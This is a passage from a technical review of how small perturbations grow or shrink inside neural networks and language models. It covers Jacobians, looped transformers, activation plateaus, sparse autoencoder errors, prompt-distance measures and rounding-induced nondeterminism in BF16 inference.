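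About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which describes rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. This figure alone is weak evidence of learned structure, because almost 99% of the eigenvalues would be complex in a matrix of the same size with independent normal entries (all but about 51 of 4,096).

### What the averaged Jacobians leave out

Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's representation through a layer without the rest of its text. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1, so their Jacobians omit the effect of changes in attention weights, which can produce attention's largest gains. The Jacobians also omit perturbations that travel from one position to another.

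Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 samples before composing them. If a layer multiplies some direction by 2 in half of the texts and by −2 in the other half, the average is zero, although the layer doubles the size of the perturbation every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared individual and averaged Jacobians from the middle of four open language models to their final layer. The singular values of the average clearly differed from those of the individual Jacobians, so the seven dominant directions found for Llama using averaged Jacobians may not dominate for any particular text.

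The calculation also kept at most 512 singular values for Llama and for OLMo's composed Jacobians. The effective ranks of 436 and 326 may therefore be underestimates, and if they are, the real narrowing is larger.

### Which parts of a transformer amplify

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek measured the gains of the separate parts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning transformer with 28 layers. They repeated these measurements on Phi-4-mini, with qualitatively identical results.

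The largest gain of the feed-forward block was above 1 in every layer. The average squared gain, which describes a perturbation in a random direction, was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both rose towards the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues predicted the average from the overall size of the weights and the activity of the neurons, using an approximation from random-network theory in which correlations between neurons cancel out. The prediction followed the measurement closely, so the theory still works for this average after training.

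A perturbation can change attention's output by changing both the values that attention averages and the weights of the average. At any one position, the matrices that produce the values limit the first effect, because averaging cannot produce a change larger than the largest change in the values. The second effect nearly vanishes when all the weight is on one token. Jaca and colleagues found that the entropy of the attention weights, which measures their spread, was between 40% and 80% of its maximum, so a perturbation could still change the weights.

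The largest gain of the whole attention block, over perturbations to all tokens at once, exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the text's length. Castin and colleagues had found slower growth on real text in BERT and GPT-2, roughly as the fourth root of length, so the rate may depend on the model.

Normalisation shrinks perturbations when the typical entry of the representation is larger than 1, and amplifies them when the representation is shorter. Jaca and colleagues describe it as the step that counteracts expansion, which is true only in the first case. Normalisation also removes the part of a perturbation parallel to the representation from the block's input, but the residual path preserves that part.

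These gains do not determine what happens to a perturbation in the complete model, so Jaca and colleagues also slightly perturbed the starting vector of a single token and tracked the perturbation through all the layers. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers.

The perturbation could shrink where the feed-forward gains were highest because those gains apply after normalisation. If the typical entry of the residual stream is 20, normalisation shortens a perturbation to at most a twentieth of its length, and a block with a gain of 3 then adds a vector at most 15% as long as the original perturbation. The total perturbation grows by up to about 1% if that vector is at right angles to the original, and shrinks by up to 15% if it points the opposite way.

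Blocks with random weights tend to lengthen a perturbation slightly, so the shrinkage in the last layers is a sign that the trained blocks cancel part of the difference. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model's next-token prediction is becoming fixed at this stage, but they did not test this.

In the middle layers, the size of the perturbation was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the initial perturbation doubles the later one, as a Jacobian predicts. The prediction failed for the smallest perturbations because the model used 16-bit numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, these numbers are about 0.0005 apart, and changes much smaller than that were lost in rounding error. The experiment tested only random directions and a narrow range of sizes, so it does not show that the response is proportional for every perturbation.

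### A vector added during processing

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added much larger perturbations to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They made a vector for a concept such as betrayal by averaging the model's activations on sentences about it and subtracting the average for contrasting sentences. They then scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the residual stream at a chosen layer.

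Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed representations returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens the perturbation.

The two measurements do not fully establish that the perturbation shrinks. Cosine similarity rises whenever the representation becomes longer relative to the perturbation. If a perturbation of length 6 is at right angles to a representation of length 10, the cosine is 0.86, but if the representation grows to 100 and the perturbation keeps its length, the cosine rises to 0.998. The component along the added vector can also fall because the layers turn the perturbation in another direction, which the Jacobians suggest is common in Llama's early layers. Showing that the perturbation shrinks would require reporting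 its total length.

The perturbation could still affect the answer after it had faded. Hahami and colleagues gave the model ten sentences, added a vector to the tokens of one, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. When they added the vector at layer 2 with a strength of 5, the model was right 88% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. When they added it at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance.

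In a version with five sentences, they traced how the information reached the answer. After they added the vector at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the disturbed sentence. They also converted the last token's representation at each layer directly into logits. The correct sentence number ranked first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, against 20% by chance. While the perturbation was fading at the disturbed sentence, attention had already carried its effect to the position where the model answers, so measurements at that sentence alone would miss the effect.

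Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure of late additions to the small number of remaining layers and to the decay. Relative size may also matter, because they used vectors of the same absolute length at every layer. The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, so an added vector of fixed length is relatively smaller in a late layer.

### One block repeated many times

A Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has no such limit because it has finitely many layers. One can only calculate a finite-time exponent, ln(s)/T, where s is the gain over T layers. A gain of 1,000 over 32 layers gives an exponent of about 0.22, which does not predict the gain of a 33rd layer.

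A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run for as long as needed. *LoopCD* (2026) describes the language model Huginn-0125 as having two entry layers, four layers that normally repeat 32 times, and two exit layers. With those repeats, the model is 132 layers deep but stores weights for only 8.

If each pass through the repeated layers shrinks the difference between any two nearby representations to at most L times its previous size, with L below 1, the representation approaches a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that after T passes its distance from that point is at most Lᵀ times the original distance. With L = 0.9, at most about 3% of the distance remains after 32 passes. Training does not guarantee this contraction, but *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that many looped models settle into a constant cycle, in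 which each layer produces the same representation on every pass.

Contraction of this kind need not make different prompts look alike. In some designs the model adds the original input again on every pass, so each prompt has its own fixed point. The loop then removes disturbances to its state while keeping the difference between prompts. For example, if L is 0.9 and a change of prompt shifts every update by 0.01, the two fixed points can be up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 apart.

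In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) measured the long-run growth rate in small looped transformers. They trained the models to simulate Rule 30, a cellular automaton that updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Each pass through the loop had to perform one update. They trained the models on 1 to 12 updates and tested them on up to 60.

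The plain loop computes x + Δ(x), where Δ(x) is what the block adds. A second version computes 0.9x + Δ(x), which keeps only 90% of the old state, and a third keeps 50%. LSTM-UT adds a separate memory with a learned forgetting mechanism. The growth rates below are for infinitesimal errors between passes 31 and 60, and the results are averages over five trained models of each type.

| Model | Growth rate per pass | Passes to halve a small error | Fully correct rows after 60 passes | Recovery from a large error |
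|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain loop | +0.039 | 39 | 0% | 8% |
| Keeps 90% | −0.098 | 6 | 99.6% | 52% |
| Keeps 50% | −0.480 | 1 | 99.98% | 82% |
| LSTM-UT | −0.039 | 4 | 99.7% | 63% |

The plain loop's positive rate is not strong evidence on its own, because it varied a good deal between trained models and most of them had already begun to fail before pass 31. The version that keeps 90% is more informative because it differs from the plain loop only in that factor. Multiplying by 0.9 alone would give a rate of ln 0.9, or −0.105, which accounts for almost all of the measured contraction.

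Shrinking small errors did not ensure recovery from large ones. For the last column, Kavuncu and Hafez rotated the state by 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees). They counted a recovery if a model that had begun to make mistakes went back to applying Rule 30 correctly, even to the wrong row. After a rotation of 1 radian, fewer than 1% of the failed runs recovered in the version that keeps 90%. A negative rate means only that errors shrink close to the original path, and a large disturbance can push the state out of that region.

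Immediately after the smaller rotation, most types of model still gave the correct row in at least 99.6% of cases, but 56% to 100% of the runs went wrong at a later pass.

A loop can have large gains at every step without being chaotic. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), which studies a model whose output becomes its next input, notes that the Lyapunov exponent cannot exceed the logarithm of each step's largest gain, averaged over the steps. The exponent can therefore be positive only if that average is positive, but a positive average does not guarantee a positive exponent. For example, the earlier two matrices that undo each other both have a largest gain of 2, yet when they are applied in turn, no difference grows in the long run.

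### Layer, direction and size

The measurements disagree much less when they use the same kind of perturbation. In the small DeepSeek model, a random change to a token's vector grows in the early layers and shrinks in the late ones, so an experiment that starts halfway through the network can find decay where one that starts at the input finds growth. The results also depend on whether distance is absolute or relative, particularly when the norm of the residual stream grows with depth.

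The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. Ostrow and colleagues measured how strongly perturbations in the middle layer of four language models affected the final representations of later tokens. Perturbations along the directions in which the models' own representations vary most had a surprisingly large effect compared with random ones. The layer cushion captures a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose layers amplify real images more than random noise. A network can therefore push two real inputs apart while suppressing random noise as large as the difference between them. Tests with random noise alone would underestimate how far apart two similar prompts can move.

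Rule 30 also requires a model to expand some differences and contract others. In this chaotic automaton, changing one cell can alter many others after a few updates. A model that simulates it correctly must let the difference between two valid rows spread while shrinking the small numerical errors around each row. The same layers must do both, so whether the model is stable depends on which differences are considered.

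The size of a perturbation determines whether a Jacobian can predict how it grows or shrinks. In a 16-bit model, very small perturbations are lost to rounding error. Somewhat larger ones can grow in proportion to their initial size, as Jaca and colleagues found. Still larger ones can change which neurons are active or which token receives the most attention, and the original Jacobian then no longer applies.

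### What Jacobians at sampled points can miss

A Jacobian covers every direction at one point, but only very small changes there. Consider the function

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.01))),

which switches from almost 0 to almost 1 near x = 0.01. At x = 0 its slope is about 0.045, so the Jacobian predicts that a step of 0.02 will change the output by 0.0009. The true change is almost 1, a gain of about 50. The slope at x = 0.02 is just as small, so measuring at both ends would not reveal the jump. Attention can behave in this way when a small change makes a different token win most of the weight.

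A guarantee requires a bound on the gain along a whole path between the two inputs. No number of samples from ordinary text can provide this bound, because the points between two texts are usually not texts themselves. High gains may also be concentrated where samples are rare. Storm and colleagues (2024), cited by Fernando and Guitchounts, found that the largest finite-time exponents in small fully connected networks form ridges along the boundaries between classes. Most inputs that a network classifies confidently lie away from those boundaries, so a sample of such inputs can show modest gains even if the network reacts strongly to small changes near a boundary.

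## Experiments in which equal distances have unequal effects

Researchers can test whether distance predicts output by fixing the length of a perturbation, varying its direction, and checking whether the output changes by about the same amount each time. Distance did not predict output in the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, where carefully chosen perturbations changed every label but larger random noise caused no errors. Later experiments tracked such perturbations through the layers and made similar comparisons inside language models.

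### Image classifiers

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tried to protect the image classifier Inception v3 from adversarial images by training a second network, a denoiser, to restore the original pixels before classification. The strongest attacks in their tests could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. On these images, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but Inception v3's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A simpler denoiser left an error of 0.0360, more than twice as much, but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

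To explain this, the paper measures the relative distance between the original and altered images at each layer, averaged over 30 images. The small error left by the better denoiser grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was almost as large as the error from untreated adversarial images and much larger than the error from Gaussian noise. The paper does not state whether the Gaussian noise was the same size as the adversarial perturbations, so that comparison is only suggestive. The comparison between denoised and untreated adversarial images is stronger, because the denoised images started with a smaller perturbation but ended with nearly as large an error.

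Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to restore the classifier's logits instead of the pixels. Accuracy on the same strong attacks rose to 69.2%, close to the unprotected classifier's 76.7% on clean images. Yet the denoiser's output images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images were. The attacks did not take the denoiser into account, so these figures do not measure its accuracy against an attacker who knew about it.

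Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for sensitive directions in AlexNet by computing Jacobians from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Over 500 photographs, the largest gain (the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change) for a tiny perturbation was 1.44. Over a million pairs of different photographs, the largest gain was 0.0073, about 1/200 as large. The most sensitive direction varies from one photograph to the next, and the gain along it falls quickly as the step gets longer, so it adds little to the gain between two ordinary photographs.

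Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs along the most sensitive direction, chosen to shift the hidden features as far as possible, until the predicted class changed. The perturbations had a length of the order of 1,000, or about 1% of the length of the image vector. Spread evenly over the image's 154,587 colour values, that is about 2.5 levels out of 255 for each. One picture of a king snake was reclassified as a "loggerhead turtle". Zou and colleagues also tried 1,000 random directions for each photograph, and the sensitive direction was more effective than most of them. Because it was chosen without regard to class, an attack aimed directly at the class boundary could probably succeed with a shorter step.

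### Perturbations of equal length in language models

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 and other language models. They measured the change in each model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. A perturbation's length correlated only weakly with its effect, which varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the perturbation's direction.

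An ordinary network can produce a spread that wide. Even if the loss were linear in the activations, the effect of a random perturbation would be proportional to its component along the gradient, which is sometimes close to zero. Among 1,000 random perturbations of equal length, the largest effect would typically be a few thousand times the smallest. The loss also depends on the probability of only one token, so a perturbation that redistributes probability among the other tokens can leave the loss unchanged.

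By the same reasoning, if g is the gradient of the loss and δ is the perturbation, the predicted size of the change in loss is |g·δ|. With g = (3, 0.1), the perturbations (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are equally long, but the predicted changes are 0.3 and 0.01. Olmo and colleagues found that this gradient-weighted distance generally correlated more strongly with the true change than length did, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. The prediction gets worse for large perturbations because the gradient changes along the way.

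### The errors of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it to look for directions that represent recognisable concepts. The approximation never quite matches the original vector, and the size of the error is a standard measure of the autoencoder's quality.

In 2024, Gurnee replaced hidden vectors in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and compared the effect with that of random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities much more. Gurnee called the autoencoder's errors pathological because they seemed to damage something that random noise of equal size did not.

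Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about two million tokens and confirmed the result, but they questioned the baseline. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so noise that is equally likely to point anywhere puts much of its length into directions that real text hardly uses. For a fairer comparison, they drew pairs of random vectors that vary by the same amounts in the same directions as real activations (that is, with the same covariance) and used the difference between the two vectors as the perturbation.

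These perturbations affected the output more than ordinary noise did, and their average effect was generally closer to that of the autoencoder errors. The two effects were nearly equal in layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. The errors in layer 6 had therefore seemed pathological mostly because they were compared with unusually harmless noise. They are still not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

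Some autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim note that these generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When they lengthened the error vectors, the effect on the predictions stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. A large error can thus have little effect if training has shifted it into directions that barely affect the later layers.

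### Plateaus

That delayed rise is an example of a more general pattern. In an *Interim research report* on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activation of the last token in a ten-token text, just after the first layer, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then they changed quickly. A 40-degree rotation moves the activation by 0.68 times its length, so a large perturbation had almost no effect. This flat region, or plateau, was missing when the rotation started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

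They also reported that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than towards a random one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 perturbations of each kind in steps of length 0.5. A typical activation had a length of about 56. The final-layer activations changed fastest at step 41 on average when the target was real and at step 52 when it was random, or at relative distances of about 0.37 and 0.47. Both averages had a standard deviation of about ten steps, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

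The design has a flaw that Lee and Heimersheim later identified. Moving from x towards a target t gives

(1 − α)x + αt,

so it removes part of the original activation as well as adding part of the target. Removing the original turned out to have a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction, real and covariance-matched random vectors had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the claim that directions towards real activations are special. The correction does not remove the plateaus themselves, which appear with random directions too.

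Plateaus also depend on where the perturbation starts. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations from sparse autoencoder directions, matching several statistics of real activations. The best of these behaved almost like real activations when used as targets, with the fastest change at step 43, but had less pronounced plateaus when used as starting points. The network seems to be most robust to noise around the activations it produces itself.

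### Stable regions in larger models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts and blended their last-token activations after the first layer in 50 equal steps. At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final representation had moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very", the final representation stayed almost constant, jumped near the middle of the path, then stayed almost constant again.

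Equal steps along such a path change the output by very different amounts. Suppose the first 40% of the path produces 5% of the total change, the middle 20% produces 90%, and the last 40% produces 5%. On average, a step in the middle then changes the output 36 times as much as an equal step near either end.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. With random initial weights, the curves were nearly straight, so the architecture does not produce the plateaus without training. Pairs of similar prompts, such as two sentences about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", also gave nearly straight curves in the smallest Qwen2 model. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts lie within one stable region. The evidence is indirect because they divided each curve by its final value, which hides the size of the total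 change.

A stable region is much larger than a region in which the network is linear. On a path that crossed only one visible boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer's feed-forward block switched sign. Most of these switches therefore had little effect on the output, and counting them would be a poor way to judge how much the output changes.

*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025) traces the effect largely to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding their outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each additional layer between the blending and the measurement. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks had a sharp peak at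 the boundary. Measuring them only at the two original prompts would have missed this peak. The experiments focus on a few pairs of prompts, so they are better evidence of how a plateau can form than of how common this mechanism is.

In one proposed explanation, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular, and each active concept interferes slightly with the others. A model would need to suppress this interference while still responding to real signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) derives from this idea the testable prediction that a perturbation concentrated on one concept should have more effect than an equally long one spread over several.

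The researchers estimated concept directions from contrasting pairs of prompts and compared them with mixtures of two such directions. Single directions did have more effect, in six models including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B. To describe the difference, they replaced Euclidean length with

(|a₁|ᵖ + |a₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the amounts of each concept in the perturbation. With p = 2 this is the ordinary length, and a perturbation of length 1 counts as 1 whether it lies along one of two perpendicular directions or is split equally between them. With p = 4, the split perturbation counts as only 0.84. The best fit had p above 2 for concept directions and close to 2 for random ones.

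These results extend the evidence for plateaus to newer models. Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as an exception to their findings, so the version of Gemma or the method of measurement may matter. The results are consistent with error correction but don't prove it, because any network that has learned to ignore irrelevant variation might have flat regions around its usual activations.

### Different inputs with nearly the same representation

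On a plateau, hidden representations that are far apart lead to similar outputs. Inputs that are far apart can also have almost the same hidden representation. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) slightly changed the pixels of one photograph so that its representation at a chosen hidden layer moved close to that of a completely different photograph. The altered picture still looked like the first photograph, but the later layers received almost the same vector as they would have for the second. Closeness at that layer is therefore weak evidence that two pictures look alike to a person.

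In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues used an invertible image classifier, whose final representation contains the logits and enough other numbers to reconstruct the input. They combined the logits of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. So a classifier can be too insensitive as well as too sensitive, and limiting its gain would address only excessive sensitivity.

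In a language model, many directions of change to the input must have no effect on the next token, at least for very small perturbations, because the input usually has more dimensions than the final hidden state. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) treats the token vectors of a message as continuous variables. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, each token vector and the final hidden state have 1,024 entries. A nine-token message therefore has 9,216 numbers that can vary, but they affect the next token only through the 1,024 numbers in the final hidden state, so at least 8,192 independent directions have no first-order effect. This is consistent with the theorem that different prompts almost surely have different representations, because the theorem concerns actual tokens, and most points in this continuous space do not correspond to any text.

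### Better predictors than Euclidean distance

The Fisher formula that Bell used, ½δᵀFδ, weights each direction by its effect on the next-token probabilities. Cavanagh and colleagues tested how well it works for real wording changes. They wrote messages to an imaginary bank's chatbot, chose 200 of them, and made 50 variants of each by replacing a single token with a similar one. Within each group of 51 prompts, they ranked all pairs by distance and compared this ranking with how much the model's next-token probabilities differed within each pair.

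They calculated the Fisher length √(δᵀFδ) in three ways: at one of the two prompts, as the average of the values at both, and as an average along the straight path between them. For the path, they evaluated F at six points, including the two ends. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure puts all the pairs in the right order.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---:|---:|
| Euclidean distance | 0.21 | 0.15 |
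| Cosine distance | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher length at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher length, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length along the path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The test puts Euclidean distance at a disadvantage because every variant replaces one token with a near neighbour, so the distances within a group differ little. In Qwen3, their standard deviation is about 15% of the mean. The effects on the output differ much more. Euclidean distance would probably do better on a collection that mixed tiny edits with complete rewrites, but it evidently cannot predict which of several similar edits will affect the output most.

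Most of the improvement comes from accounting for the network's Jacobian, and exactly how one measures the output matters less. When Cavanagh and colleagues replaced the Fisher weighting with the Euclidean distance between probability vectors, the correlation along the path was still 0.81 in Qwen3 and 0.86 in GPT-2.

The large gain from following the path fits the evidence for plateaus. Halfway between two prompts, the Fisher length of the same step was about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen3 and about four times in GPT-2, so measurements at the prompts miss much of the sensitivity between them. Fisher length measured only at the original message had a correlation of 0.22 with the effect of an edit in Qwen3, barely higher than the 0.21 for Euclidean distance. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.35 for Fisher length and 0.06 for Euclidean distance.

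The most accurate measure is also the least practical, because it needs both prompts and several derivative calculations between them, which take more compute than running the model once on each prompt. It can also overestimate the difference, because it counts every movement along the path even if the output later returns to where it began. The tests cover only single-token edits in two small models, with distances measured between input vectors and not at later layers.

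None of these measures can guarantee that the most probable token stays the same, because that also depends on the margin. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance at which the token changes, but this estimate is unreliable on a plateau. For example, with a margin of 5 and a gradient of length 0.05, the boundary appears to be at least 100 units away. If the plateau ends after 20 units and the gain then rises a hundredfold, the token can change within 21 units.

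## Rounding errors in running language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the perturbation. Rounding errors add small perturbations every time a language model runs, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations on different runs.

Computers store activations with a limited number of binary digits and round the result of nearly every operation. The FP32 format keeps 23 digits after the leading 1, FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, a common choice for language models, keeps only 7. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds any result between them to one of the two.

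Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

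A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each activation. Graphics processors (GPUs) can split such a sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and then combine the totals. Results differ between runs mainly because the size of the batch, the group of requests that the software processes together, varies. For a small batch, the software may split each sum among more processor cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so a user who sends the same prompt twice cannot control it. A different type or number of GPUs can also change the order. Thinking Machines show that a common explanation for the differences, that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same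 bits every time.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

A rounding difference passes through the layers like any other perturbation and slightly changes the logits. With greedy decoding, it changes the text only if the top two logits are so close that the change reverses their order. From that token on, the two runs process different inputs.

In the "know" and "have" example of Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities imply that the gap between the two logits was about 0.125 in one run and almost zero in the other. Consecutive BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would account for the change.

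Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 that gave it as "New York City". The other differences appeared later.

Such a switch is more likely in a long answer. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 500-token answer would have a 95% chance of staying the same, and a 10,000-token answer a 37% chance. This helps explain why Yuan and colleagues found the largest variation in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. The table shows standard deviations across their twelve hardware and batch settings on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. The first two models are reasoning models.

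| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The accuracy figures look dramatic partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. The output lengths are also not fully comparable, since the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Precision still had a clear effect, as over 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

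Rounding matters less when the software samples tokens at random and researchers average many answers. With 16 samples per AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six settings. With 64 samples, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points, below the 0.74 measured in FP32. When the deviation is this small, random sampling probably accounts for most of it.

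### How much the probabilities move

Comparing output texts reveals only the rounding differences that change a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities instead. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. They ran each of ten test questions 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen questions, and stopped the comparison as soon as any run produced a different token.

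About 90% of the probabilities of the ten leading tokens varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of these probabilities were close to zero, however, and so had little room to vary. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while the logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range.

Because of the softmax function, the same small change in logits moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. With only two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes each token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only about 0.1. This effect matters for sampling but not for greedy decoding, because softmax does not change which token ranks highest.

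The variation was similar across the four models and four processors, and across versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models give less reproducible answers because their leading tokens are more often nearly tied or their answers are longer, not because they are noisier. If so, counting the near-ties in a single run could show roughly how vulnerable an answer is.

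The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. However, Fu and colleagues varied the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared runs on two and four GPUs.

### Hidden differences during generation

Two runs can produce the same text for a long time even though their hidden states differ. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca and colleagues followed such pairs of runs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding. They added a random perturbation of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's token vectors. This was about the smallest difference the 16-bit calculation could register, though it was not itself a rounding error.

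In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose identical tokens at first, then one token differed, and the distance between their final-layer states jumped and soon levelled off. Before the jump, the distance sometimes shrank. An exponential curve fitted this growth poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference. The jump alone is weak evidence of chaos inside the network, because two different tokens have very different vectors. A tiny change in the logits could switch the token and cause the jump even if every layer shrank perturbations.

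They also limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of one token, the perturbation in the prompt could not reach the generated text, and the runs did not diverge. With other very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they did not diverge within the length tested, and with large windows, they diverged after a delay.

Jaca and colleagues suggest that, with a medium window, the many shared tokens dampen the perturbation at first, and then the altered prompt leaves the window. Traces of it can still pass from one generated token to the next, but with a window of w tokens, each layer can carry them forward by at most w − 1 positions. In this 28-layer model, the traces must therefore disappear after 28(w − 1) tokens, or 1,372 for a window of 50. If the two runs have chosen the same tokens until then, their calculations become identical. The experiment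 shows that attention carries the difference forward, but the model normally uses a much longer context, so the separation times may not apply to its ordinary use.

### Perturbations near the limit of precision

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens when a perturbation is so small that rounding determines its effect. They changed the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B along chosen directions, mostly in FP32, and measured the change in the final hidden state. They describe three regimes:

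- In the constant regime, the perturbation is too small to survive rounding, and the output is identical to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation changes at least some stored numbers, and the resulting rounding differences outweigh its direct effect.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough for the network's ordinary response to outweigh the rounding differences.

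For one prompt in Llama, the constant regime ended at a perturbation length of around 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 singular directions, even though their singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero. But at a length of 0.1, the directions with larger singular values produced larger changes, as the Jacobian predicts.

To see how often the output jumps, Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. The median ratio was 0, because most steps did not change the output. The mean was between 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

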